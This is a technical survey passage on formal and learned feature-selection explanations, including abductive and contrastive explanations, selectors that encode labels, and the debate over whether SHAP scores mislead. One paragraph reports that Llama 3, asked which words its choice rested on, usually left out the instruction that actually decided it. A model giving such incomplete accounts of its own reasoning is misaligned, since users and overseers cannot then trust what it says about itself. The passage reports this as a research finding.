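*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) gives an example in which three small trees predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Each tree outputs a number, and the model predicts an income below $50,000 if the sum is negative. The instance is a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales, lives outside a family household and works at most 40 hours a week. His total is −0.1089 − 0.2404 − 0.0580 = −0.4073, so the model predicts that he earns less than $50,000.

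The prediction has exactly two abductive explanations, {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}, where Status is marital status. To prove the first, fix the degree and the hours and let the other four features take any values. The highest total that the trees can then reach is

0.0770 − 0.0200 − 0.0580 = −0.0010

This is still below zero, so no change to marital status, occupation, relationship or sex can alter the predicted class. However, the same two features do not guarantee a comfortable margin, because the total can rise from −0.4073 to within a thousandth of the boundary.

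The standard algorithm for finding an abductive explanation starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. If the prediction still cannot change, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. On the income example, it makes six checks:

| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Can the prediction change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Status, Occupation, Relationship, Sex, Hours | Yes | Fix again |
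| Status | Education, Occupation, Relationship, Sex, Hours | No | Leave free |
| Occupation | Education, Relationship, Sex, Hours | No | Leave free |
| Relationship | Education, Sex, Hours | No | Leave free |
| Sex | Education, Hours | No | Leave free |
| Hours | Education | Yes | Fix again |

One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds to the inputs that the solver has to rule out. If freeing Education could change the prediction, freeing it along with other features still could, so the algorithm doesn't need to test Education again.

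### Contrastive explanations and duality

An abductive explanation shows why the model made its prediction. A contrastive explanation shows which features would have to change for the model to predict something else. Formally, it is a minimal set Y for which

there is an input z with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

The income prediction has two contrastive explanations, {Education} and {Status, Hours}. Some other level of education would be enough to change the prediction. Changing only the hours would not, because {Education, Status} would still guarantee the prediction, and changing only the marital status would not, because {Education, Hours} would still guarantee it. If both can change, neither abductive explanation remains intact, so some combination of new values changes the prediction. A contrastive explanation names only the features, while a counterfactual explanation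 also gives their new values, usually those that require the least change.

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other through minimal hitting-set duality. A set hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them, and it is a minimal hitting set if no smaller part of it also hits the collection. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A set that hits both contrastive explanations, {Education} and {Status, Hours}, must contain Education and either Status or Hours, so the abductive explanations are {Education, Status} and {Education, Hours}. A set that hits both abductive explanations must contain either Education or both Status and Hours, which gives the contrastive explanations again.

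The duality follows from the definitions. If a set S of fixed features contains no feature from some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, so the prediction can change. If S contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the free features do not include a complete one, so the prediction cannot change.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. Here, Education, Status and Hours are relevant, while Occupation, Relationship and Sex are irrelevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that, because of the duality, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one contrastive explanation.

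### Several valid subsets

The algorithm's result depends on the order in which it tests the features. If it tests Hours before Status, it frees Hours and returns {Education, Status}. Both answers are correct, but someone who sees only {Education, Hours} has no reason to suspect that marital status matters. A lender that preferred not to mention marital status could test it early and still prove that every explanation it gave was correct.

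The duality between abductive and contrastive explanations makes it possible to list every explanation without trying every subset of features. The algorithm that Yu and colleagues use proposes a set containing at least one feature from each abductive explanation found so far, then checks whether changing the features in the set can alter the prediction. If so, the set is a new contrastive explanation. If not, the features outside the set must contain an abductive explanation that is not yet on the list. The search ends when there are no new sets to propose. Counting how often each feature appears in the full list is the basis of a score called formal feature attribution.

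The list can be very long. Yu and colleagues could complete it for boosted trees that classified images of 10 × 10 pixels, but for images of 28 × 28 pixels they used the explanations found in two hours of searching as their reference. Completing the list is easier for simpler systems. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) presents a method that finds all minimal explanations for a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string of characters and accepts or rejects it. The method scales well in the paper's experiments.

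Sufficient Input Subsets also returns several subsets, but they cannot overlap. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that links each opinion word in a beer review to the nearest aspect word, such as "taste" or "smell", and scores the taste from the opinions linked to it. In the review "Tastes good, refreshing.", both {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"} are minimal and sufficient. Sufficient Input Subsets finds only one of them, because once a subset includes "Tastes", no other subset can.

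Some sufficient subsets also exist only because words were removed. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the model takes its taste score from the first "amazing". If a method masks both that word and "smell", "Tastes" is the only aspect word left, so the model links the second "amazing" to it and the score stays the same. The subset {"Tastes", second "amazing"} therefore passes the test for a minimal sufficient subset, although the model did not use the second "amazing" for its prediction on the full text. A list of every such subset would still include this one.

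### Large subsets

A guarantee for every input can require many features. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports that abductive explanations for a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, contained an average of 5.6 of the 12 features in the adult income data.

The sentence-scoring model shows why. Under deletion, {"nice"} is sufficient for the first sentence. If each free word can instead be replaced by any other word, with the commas staying where they are, "nice" is no longer sufficient, because two neighbouring free words could become "very good" and raise the output to 0.9. The smallest abductive explanations contain four of the eight words, for example "movie", both occurrences of "was", and "nice". This explanation is correct, but few readers would find it helpful, because the first three words only stop "very good" from forming.

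Many of the inputs that the solver has to consider could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) removes some of them by adding background rules. In one example, a model predicts that a married salesman with a high-school education earns more than $50,000. Without these rules, the only abductive explanation is {Education, Status, Occupation, Relationship}. His Relationship value is "Husband", so a rule that every husband is married makes Status unnecessary. The method extracts such rules from the training data and keeps only those with no exceptions there. An exception outside the data would void the guarantee, so the method also lists the rules behind each explanation for a person to check.

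An ordinary abductive explanation also fixes each feature at exactly one value. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* removes this restriction by allowing a set of values for each feature, so "age is 37" might become "age is between 30 and 45". An inflated explanation names no fewer features, but its guarantee applies to more people.

One can also relax the guarantee itself. A probabilistic version of the abductive explanation requires the prediction to stay the same for at least a share δ of the possible inputs:

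P( f(z) = f(x), given that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ δ

In the sentence example, suppose the model knows 10,000 words and each free word is equally likely to be any of them. If only "nice" is fixed, five pairs of neighbouring words could become "very good", each with a probability of one in 100 million. Fixing "nice" therefore preserves the prediction for all but about one in 20 million texts, so the short explanation {"nice"} is valid again for any reasonable δ. The formula is the same as the precision condition for Anchors, but Anchors draws more realistic inputs and estimates the probability from a sample.

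The relaxation makes the search harder, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For example, a model with two yes-or-no features might output 1 unless x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the instance to explain might be (1, 1). With nothing fixed, three of the four inputs give 1, so the probability is ¾. Fixing x₁ at 1 lowers it to ½. If δ is 0.7 and the algorithm tries to free x₂ first, the probability is ½, so it fixes x₂ again. It then frees x₁, which raises the probability to 1, and returns {x₂}. This result is not minimal, because the empty set already meets the requirement. Checking a subset also becomes harder, because one counterexample is no longer enough to reject it and the method must count the counterexamples or estimate their number.

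### Computational cost and neural networks

The amount of computation needed to find an exact explanation depends on the model and on whether the user wants a minimal subset or the smallest one. A minimal subset is not always the smallest. If a model approves a loan when the applicant either owns a house or has both a job and savings, an applicant with all three has two minimal explanations, {house} and {job, savings}, but only {house} is the smallest.

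A single decision tree is easy to explain. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that lists, for each path leading to a different prediction, the features whose values in the instance block that path. Any minimal set of features that includes at least one from each list is an abductive explanation. If the lists are {3}, {5} and {2, 5}, for instance, the explanation is {3, 5}. The method takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that polynomial time is also enough to find all the contrastive explanations of a tree's prediction, but not to find all the minimal sufficient subsets.

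For boosted trees, finding even one minimal subset is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The algorithm that frees one feature at a time needs only one check per feature, but each check can be a hard problem. Finding the smallest subset is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder still. The algorithm must search over candidate subsets, and confirming that any one of them is sufficient requires ruling out every counterexample. Deciding whether a feature is relevant can be equally hard, for example when the model is a list of alternative rules.

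These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Ignatiev and colleagues found that their method's run times for boosted trees were generally comparable to those of LIME and Anchors. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that specialised encodings can explain random forests at scale and boosted trees efficiently, though they still describe scalability as an important challenge for such optimisation methods in general.

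Neural networks are harder because the solver has to reason about every layer at once. Ignatiev and colleagues found in 2019 that abductive reasoning was far more efficient with their encoding of boosted trees than with an earlier encoding of neural networks. One compromise is to let the free features change only slightly, such as by a small amount of brightness in each pixel. The solver then checks whether a small change to some of the inputs can alter the prediction, which tools for verifying a network's robustness already do. The resulting explanation is proven only for inputs close to the instance.

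Létoffé and colleagues describe another option, which is to check a sample of inputs and the model's outputs for them instead of all possible inputs. A subset of features is sufficient if every sampled input that has the same values as the instance for those features also gets the same prediction. This works for a network of any size because it needs only inputs and outputs. Unlike Anchors, it allows no exceptions within the sample, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the sample.

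## Selectors learned by a neural network

Most of the methods described so far start a new search for every prediction, which can be too slow for a service that explains thousands of predictions a day. The alternative is to train a second neural network, called a selector, which reads an input and returns a subset of features in a single pass. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach amortised, because the work of training is spread over all later explanations. In *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), a selector explained 10,000 inputs faster than LIME and KernelSHAP did, even with its training time included.

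The selector's training signal comes from another network, the predictor, which predicts the output from the selected features alone. A selection counts as good if it contains few features and the predictor does well with them. The selector can't be trained directly on the right features because they are what the user wants to find out.

### Rationale models

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a pair of networks for text. The selector marks each word t with zₜ = 1 (keep) or zₜ = 0 (drop), and the kept words, called the rationale, go to the predictor. Both networks learn to minimise

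cost(S) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalises every word kept. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

Networks learn from gradients, which show how the cost responds to a slight change in each weight. A word is either in or out, so a slight change usually has no effect at all. Lei and colleagues get around this by having the selector output probabilities, which do change smoothly, and by using the identity

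gradient of the expected cost = E[ cost(S) × gradient of log p(S | x) ]

The training procedure samples a few selections, computes the loss for each, and makes selections with a low loss more likely and those with a high loss less likely. This is called a score-function estimate. It works for any loss but is noisy because it uses only a few of the possible selections.

On beer reviews, 96.3% of the words that the selector kept for a beer's appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention weights. The selector was trained without marked-up rationales. The result shows that the words were on the right topic, but not how the predictor used them.

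### L2X and INVASE

L2X, the method of Chen and colleagues, explains a model that already exists. Its selector picks exactly k features for each input, and the aim is to

maximise I(Xₛ; Y), with |S| = k

where Y is the model's output and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the selected features reduces uncertainty about Y. Computing I would require the true probability of Y given every possible subset. L2X replaces that probability with the predictor's estimate q and trains both networks to maximise

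E[ log q(Y | xₛ) ]

Up to a constant, this quantity is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal when q is exact. The predictor receives zeros in place of the unselected features.

To make the choice trainable, L2X uses the Gumbel-softmax trick. If the selector gives feature i the probability pᵢ, the method adds random noise Gᵢ and computes

cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

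With a small τ (L2X uses 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on one feature, so the result resembles a random pick. But the weights still vary smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass through them. L2X makes k such draws, gives each feature the largest weight it received, and multiplies the input by these weights. Some later rationale models, including the one in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), also use this technique.

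A fixed k is awkward when some predictions depend on two features and others on ten. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced in *INVASE* (2019), lets the number vary. Its selector gives each feature a separate probability of being kept, and a penalty discourages large subsets:

maximise E[ log q(Y | xₛ) − log b(Y | x) − λ|S| ]

Here b is a third network that takes every feature as input. Yoon and colleagues call it the baseline network, but it is unrelated to the baseline that stands in for removed features. Its term does not depend on S, so it does not affect which selection is best. It makes the score-function estimate less noisy by distinguishing poor selections from inputs that are hard to predict even with every feature.

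### How a selection can encode the answer

In all of these methods the selector sees the whole input, and the predictor can often tell which features were selected, so the choice itself can carry information. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) illustrates this with patients who have either bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. Suppose that the two are equally common and that the diagnosis requires both a blood test and a temperature reading. A selector could pick height for every patient with pneumonia and hair colour for every patient with a cold. The predictor then only has to learn that receiving a height means pneumonia and receiving a hair colour means a cold. It is always right, although neither feature has any bearing on the diagnosis.

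This code scores better under INVASE's objective than a selection that does not use it. When the predictor assigns probability 1 to the correct label, its log-likelihood is log 1 = 0, so only the penalty remains (leaving out the baseline term).

| Selected for pneumonia | Selected for a cold | Predictor's accuracy | Objective | Accuracy possible from the values alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, temperature | Blood test, temperature | 100% | −2λ | 100% |
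| Height | Hair colour | 100% | −λ | 50% |
| Height | Nothing | 100% | −λ/2 | 50% |

Jethani and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the features determine the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, then the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor with a size penalty never selects more than one feature. They prove this by counting the possible patterns of selected features. With d features, there are d + 1 patterns that select at most one, which is enough to give every class its own pattern. If the class is uncertain, patterns can encode probabilities instead. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 patterns that select at most two pixels, and each could encode a different set of class probabilities.

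The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach, but L2X came close to it on images of handwritten digits. It identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy when limited to one pixel per image.

A selector can also omit a feature that matters just as much as the ones it picks. Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven features, which earlier work had used as a benchmark. In one dataset, the output depends on x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. The switch feature x₁₁ therefore matters for every input. But selecting {x₁, x₂} already reveals that x₁₁ is negative, so adding x₁₁ would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. They prove that the best joint solution omits such switches whenever each branch uses a different set of features.

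### REAL-X and EVAL-X

The code works only if the predictor learns it. REAL-X, the alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose, prevents this by training the predictor on random subsets R, in which each feature has a ½ chance of being kept regardless of the input:

predictor: maximise E[ log q(Y | x_R) ]

selector: maximise E[ log q(Y | xₛ) − λ|S| ], without adjusting the predictor

In the pneumonia example, this predictor receives a filled-in height equally often for both diagnoses, so it learns that height is uninformative and gives each diagnosis a probability of ½. A selector that picks height now scores log ½ ≈ −0.69 before the penalty. Selecting the blood test and temperature still scores 0 before the penalty, so it has the higher total score if the penalty is small.

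EVAL-X uses the same idea to check other methods. It trains a separate network on random subsets of the features and measures how well that network predicts from the features a selector picked. The table gives results for the digits and, as ranges, for the three artificial datasets with a switch.

| Measure | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs for which the method selected the switch | 100% | 24–62% | 38–47% |
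| Share of the features that matter that it found | 94–98% | 79–81% | 80–86% |
| Share of its selected features that don't matter | 3–11% | 19–22% | 1–3% |
| Digits: accuracy of its own predictor | 93.8% | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X | 86.7% | 11.4% | 50.3% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. REAL-X does better on most measures but selects more useless features than INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute these extra features to the difficulty of predicting well from random subsets. They also tested a jointly trained version of REAL-X with the same gradient method and penalty. Under EVAL-X, its accuracy on the digits was 56.9%, compared with 92.8% for the original, so training the predictor separately probably explains most of REAL-X's advantage.

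REAL-X has a built-in advantage under EVAL-X because its selector trains against a predictor of the same kind. The artificial data are better evidence because the right features are known. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate networks, one for every subset of the eleven features. EVAL-X's scores (areas under the ROC curve) were at most 0.03 lower than those of the separate networks, and REAL-X came first under both evaluations.

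### A definition of encoding

Jethani and colleagues showed that encoding happens but did not define it in general. Puli and colleagues do so by comparing two probabilities. Let v be a set of features and a their values. A selector encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

P(y | xᵥ = a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | xᵥ = a)

For a patient who is 170 cm tall, the probability of pneumonia is ½ given the height alone, but 1 given both the height and the fact that the selector chose it. A selector that always picks the same features cannot encode the label this way, because its choice gives no information about the label.

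With this definition, Puli and colleagues prove that the selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score, which is the average log-probability of the true output, never encodes. But if neither reaches the maximum, a selection that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. In their example, a, b and c are fair coin flips. The output y matches a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c = 0.

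| Selection | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| c, plus a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 | −0.33 | No |
| Only a if c = 1, only b if c = 0 | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always a | −0.61 | No |
| Always c | −0.69 | No |

If the user allows only one feature, the encoding selection scores best. A penalty can have the same effect. For λ between about 0.12 and 0.25, selecting only the coin that matters scores better than also selecting c or selecting nothing. REAL-X can therefore still produce encoding selections. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature on simulated data with a similar switch, its selections followed the encoding pattern for at least 80% of inputs. On a task with pictures of cats and dogs, they did so for every input.

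Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the information that the choice of features adds about y once the selected features' values are known. For any encoding selection and any non-encoding one, a large enough α gives the non-encoding selection a higher score, but the α needed depends on the pair. The experiments used α = 20.

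They also applied STRIPE-X to explanations written by Llama 3, a language model. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, and some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. The prompt asked Llama 3 to list every word it based its choice on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the ending that determined which adjective applied.

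### Selectors designed not to encode

Another approach is to restrict the selector's input. SUWR, the method in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), selects features over several rounds. Each decision can use only the values of features already selected, so it cannot encode a value that SUWR has not yet read. In the coin example, SUWR could select c and then, depending on the value of c, select a or b. A drawback is that SUWR cannot drop a feature after reading its value, even if the feature turns out to be useless.

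Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to joint training but hide the selector's choice from the predictor. Their method fills the gaps with random values from the data instead of zeros. In the pneumonia example, every form then has a plausible height and a plausible hair colour, so the predictor can't see which one the selector picked. The method also avoids yes-or-no choices during training by giving each feature a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1 and mixing the true value with a random one:

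zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ

The networks minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on the average weight. This penalty starts near zero and grows during training. Features with weights above 0.5 count as selected.

On artificial data with the same rules as before, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both selected the switch at a median rate of 100%, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. Ellinson and colleagues explain that INVASE's rate is close to half because a zero in the switch's place can stand for one side of the switch, so the selector needs to include the switch only on the other side. Training and explanation together took 5 seconds for Hide&Seek, 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

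Hide&Seek's guarantee against encoding requires weights of exactly 0 or 1 and random replacement values that fit the selected features (conditional replacement). In practice it uses partial weights and marginal replacement, so a feature with a weight of 0.4 counts as unselected even though part of its true value reaches the predictor. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of leakage in their tests, even with strongly correlated features, but choosing the right features was harder on real credit-card records with artificial labels. For the three rules with a switch, Hide&Seek found 87–96% of the features that mattered, more than INVASE or REAL-X, but 28–39% of its selections were wrong. For a simpler rule, a sum of four squares, it found only 67% of them, while INVASE found them all with no false selections.

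These tests need artificial labels because nobody knows which features are the right ones for real labels. EVAL-X and STRIPE-X don't require that knowledge, but they rely on networks that must predict well from any of the 2^d subsets of the d features. Puli and colleagues warn that errors in those networks can distort the scores.

Even a selector that never encodes the prediction in its choice of features may not explain the model a user cares about. A selector trained on real diagnoses finds features that predict the disease. To explain a particular model, it has to train on that model's outputs, as L2X does. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (2021) argues that this may not be enough, because mutual information does not always reflect causal influence. Like conditional replacement, L2X can credit a feature that the model never uses if that feature always matches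 one the model does use.

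## Where importance and relevance come apart

A selector that encodes the answer fails by its own standard, but attribution and selection can conflict even when both are calculated exactly. An example is the sentence-scoring model's second sentence, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." Only "nice", "very" and "good" can affect the output, so there are eight combinations to consider.

| Words kept | Output |
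|---|---|
| None, or only "very" | 0 |
| Only "good" | 0.6 |
| "nice", alone or with one of the other two words | 0.7 |
| "very" and "good", with or without "nice" | 0.9 |

The Shapley value of each word is the average of what it adds over the six possible orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | "good" adds | "nice" adds | "very" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nice", "very", "good" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
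| "nice", "good", "very" | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "very", "nice", "good" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| "very", "good", "nice" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "good", "nice", "very" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "good", "very", "nice" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |

The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, because those two words together give 0.9 and neither does so alone. This subset includes "very" and leaves out "nice", even though the score for "nice" is about three times as high. Keeping only the two highest-scoring words, "good" and "nice", would give an output of 0.7, which counts as a different prediction.

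Camburu and colleagues argue that both answers are correct. Shapley values come from the problem of dividing a gain fairly among players, so they average what a feature adds to every possible partial input. The score for "nice" comes entirely from the four orders in which it is added before "very good" is complete. Without "good", the model would fall back on "nice", not "very", so "nice" matters more than "very" across shortened versions of the sentence. The minimal sufficient subset concerns only the full sentence, where the model stops at "very good" and never reaches the rule for "nice".

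This difference does not exactly match the one between attribution and selection. Occlusion is an attribution method, but it removes words only from the full sentence. It gives "very" and "good" scores of 0.2 each and "nice" a score of 0, which agrees with the subset.

The two kinds of explanation agree on many inputs. If a review contains only one of the model's three phrases, as in "The movie was good.", both identify the same words. Camburu and colleagues think that such cases have helped to hide the difference. They also question a user study by Lundberg and Lee, which described three people with scores of 5, 4 and 0 who earned money according to the highest score among them. All the participants divided the 5 units as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee did not state how many people took part or what instructions they received. The story was also about sharing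 money, which encourages people to divide it fairly. Participants might have answered differently if asked which scores were enough to earn the 5 units, since the highest score was enough alone.

### What each kind misses

Shapley values do not reveal redundancy. In the beer review "Tastes good, refreshing.", they are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing", and a user cannot tell from these values that either opinion word would be enough. The review's two minimal sufficient subsets show this, but many selection methods return only one of them.

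Subsets can leave out features that cancel each other. Another model from Camburu and colleagues adds up the scores for all aspects of a beer and limits the total to between −1 and 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste.", it adds 1 for the appearance, 0.6 for the smell and −0.6 for the taste, and outputs 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" are sufficient for that output, so a minimal subset can omit the smell and the taste, although many readers would want to know about both. The Shapley values include them but are hard to interpret. They are 0.52 for "amazing", 0.40 for "good", −0.23 for "bad", 0.15 for "smell", 0.12 for "appearance" and 0.03 for "taste". These values do not show that the good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly. They also make "taste" look far less important than "smell", although the model treats all three aspects equally.

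Removing words can distort both kinds of explanation. Given "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell.", a model that scores only the smell outputs −0.3 because of "peculiar", and the subset {"peculiar", "smell"} reflects this. But removing "Tastes" makes "smell" the nearest aspect word to "horrible", and the output drops to −1. Shapley values average over such cases, so "Tastes" scores 0.26 and "horrible" −0.14, while "peculiar" scores only −0.13. Replacing "horrible" with "amazing" leaves the output at −0.3, but the score for "peculiar" doubles to −0.27 and that for "Tastes" falls to 0.02.

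The same kind of distortion affects selection instead in the example "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." It makes the second "amazing" part of a sufficient subset, although the model takes its taste score from the first. Here the Shapley values are closer to how the model works, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

Camburu and colleagues suggest that using both explanations together may help. For the sentence-scoring model's first sentence, a user would learn that "nice" is enough and that "good" is redundant but still informative to the model. They believe the combination would also reveal the cancellation in the beer review, because words outside the sufficient subset have large scores. That seems optimistic, because redundant words can also have large scores, as "good" does in the first sentence. The user would still have to work out whether the words were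 redundant or cancelled each other out.

### A score of zero for the deciding feature

Létoffé and colleagues demonstrate the same conflict without deleting words, using a model with two features, each equal to 0 or 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

The instance is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is, but fixing x₂ at 1 does not. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

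For the SHAP scores, suppose that all four inputs are equally likely. The average outputs are

v(∅) = (1 + 1 − ½ + 3/2)/4 = ¾

v({x₁}) = 1

v({x₂}) = (1 + 3/2)/2 = 5/4

v({x₁, x₂}) = 1

and averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

The feature that settles the output scores zero, and the feature that cannot change it at this instance gets all the credit.

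A score of exactly zero requires carefully chosen outputs, but the ranking is reversed for a range of outputs. If the output for (0, 0) stays at −½, x₂ has the larger absolute score whenever the output for (0, 1) is between 1 and 2½. Using a fixed baseline instead of an average doesn't necessarily correct the ranking. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 1.

### The argument that SHAP scores mislead

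Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP scores can mislead the people who use them, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People read a SHAP score as the feature's importance for the prediction, and a score of zero as no importance.
2. An irrelevant feature has no importance for the prediction, and a relevant feature has some.
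3. For some models, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP score while a relevant feature has a score of zero.
4. For those models, the scores therefore give people false beliefs about which features matter.

The two-feature model proves that such mismatches exist. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) looked for a milder mismatch in two published decision trees, where an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one. They found it for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a medical tree (19.7%) and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that judges ripeness (16.8%). In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, it affected between 11.5% and 33.3% of the inputs they tested. The problem therefore also occurs in models that were not contrived to produce it. The figures for the trees count every possible combination of values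 once, so they do not show how often the mismatch would affect real patients.

The claim about how people read the scores is also plausible. Létoffé and colleagues get the interpretation of a zero score as "no importance" from earlier work that SHAP builds on, and many users see only a ranking.

The weak point is the claim that only relevant features can be important. One reason to accept it is that an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, once the features in any one abductive explanation have their original values. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue from adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that get a different prediction. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that alters the prediction. Because they place no limit on the size of the changes, these minimal sets are the contrastive explanations,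 and the result already follows from the duality described earlier. It therefore adds no independent support for the claim.

Létoffé and colleagues also call a score "misleading" if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. The two-feature model is enough to prove that SHAP scores can be misleading in this sense. Whether they can be misleading in the ordinary sense still depends on whether relevance is the right standard of importance.

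### The reply that SHAP answers a different question

A defender of SHAP can accept the arithmetic but reject that standard. SHAP scores divide a change in expected output among the features. This follows from completeness, which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) calls local accuracy. In the two-feature model, the scores must add up to ¼, because the expected output rises from ¾ to 1. Learning only that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from ¾ to 5/4, although it guarantees nothing. Learning that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output by ¼ if x₂ is unknown and lowers it by ¼ if x₂ is known. The score of x₁ is zero because these two effects cancel, even though x₁ does affect the output.

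The conflict in this model also depends on treating the output as a quantity. An abductive explanation concerns only whether the output stays the same, so it makes no difference whether a changed output is 3/2 or −½. If the scores are instead computed from a function that is 1 when the model outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0, which matches their relevance.

Importance and relevance can conflict even in yes-or-no models. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant owns a house or has savings, and it approves an applicant who has a house but no savings. The only abductive explanation is {house}, so savings are irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the SHAP scores are 3/8 for the house and −1/8 for the lack of savings. The negative score is reasonable as a measure of expectations, because learning that someone has no savings lowers their chance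 of approval from 3/4 to 1/2, but the score doesn't help explain what secured this approval.

The medical tree contains a similar case. For one patient without petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), the abductive explanations are {age, zone} and {age, vomiting}, where zone is the kind of area the patient lives in. Petechiae are irrelevant to this prediction but score −0.143, while zone and vomiting score 0.045 each. Another patient has petechiae, which guarantee the same prediction. The absence of petechiae is therefore evidence against the prediction, so a negative score is sensible even though the first patient's age and zone are enough to guarantee the prediction.

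Zero scores for relevant features are more dangerous. For the patient with petechiae, the feature zone belongs to an abductive explanation with age, seizures and headache, but its SHAP score is 0. Someone who discarded every feature with a zero score would lose this explanation, which is one of the four sets of features that guarantee the prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that importance and relevance are different measures. They answer that irrelevant features should have no importance and relevant features should have some, but that is the premise in dispute. Their argument succeeds against using a SHAP ranking to find out which features guaranteed a prediction, but it does not show that the scores divide the expected change in output incorrectly.

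In a 2025 defence of SHAP quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, He and Shaposhnik acknowledge the reported limitations but point to the method's wide use and its contribution to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues respond that popularity cannot establish rigour. The discoveries are some evidence that features with high scores can be worth studying, but they do not show what a score of zero means.

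*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining the answers to database queries, accepts that SHAP scores have theoretical drawbacks and proposes other measures based on the Shapley value. It also notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of models, so no known method can quickly compute a score that always respects relevance. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected SHAP scores, which use sufficiency as the value function.

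### Continuous models

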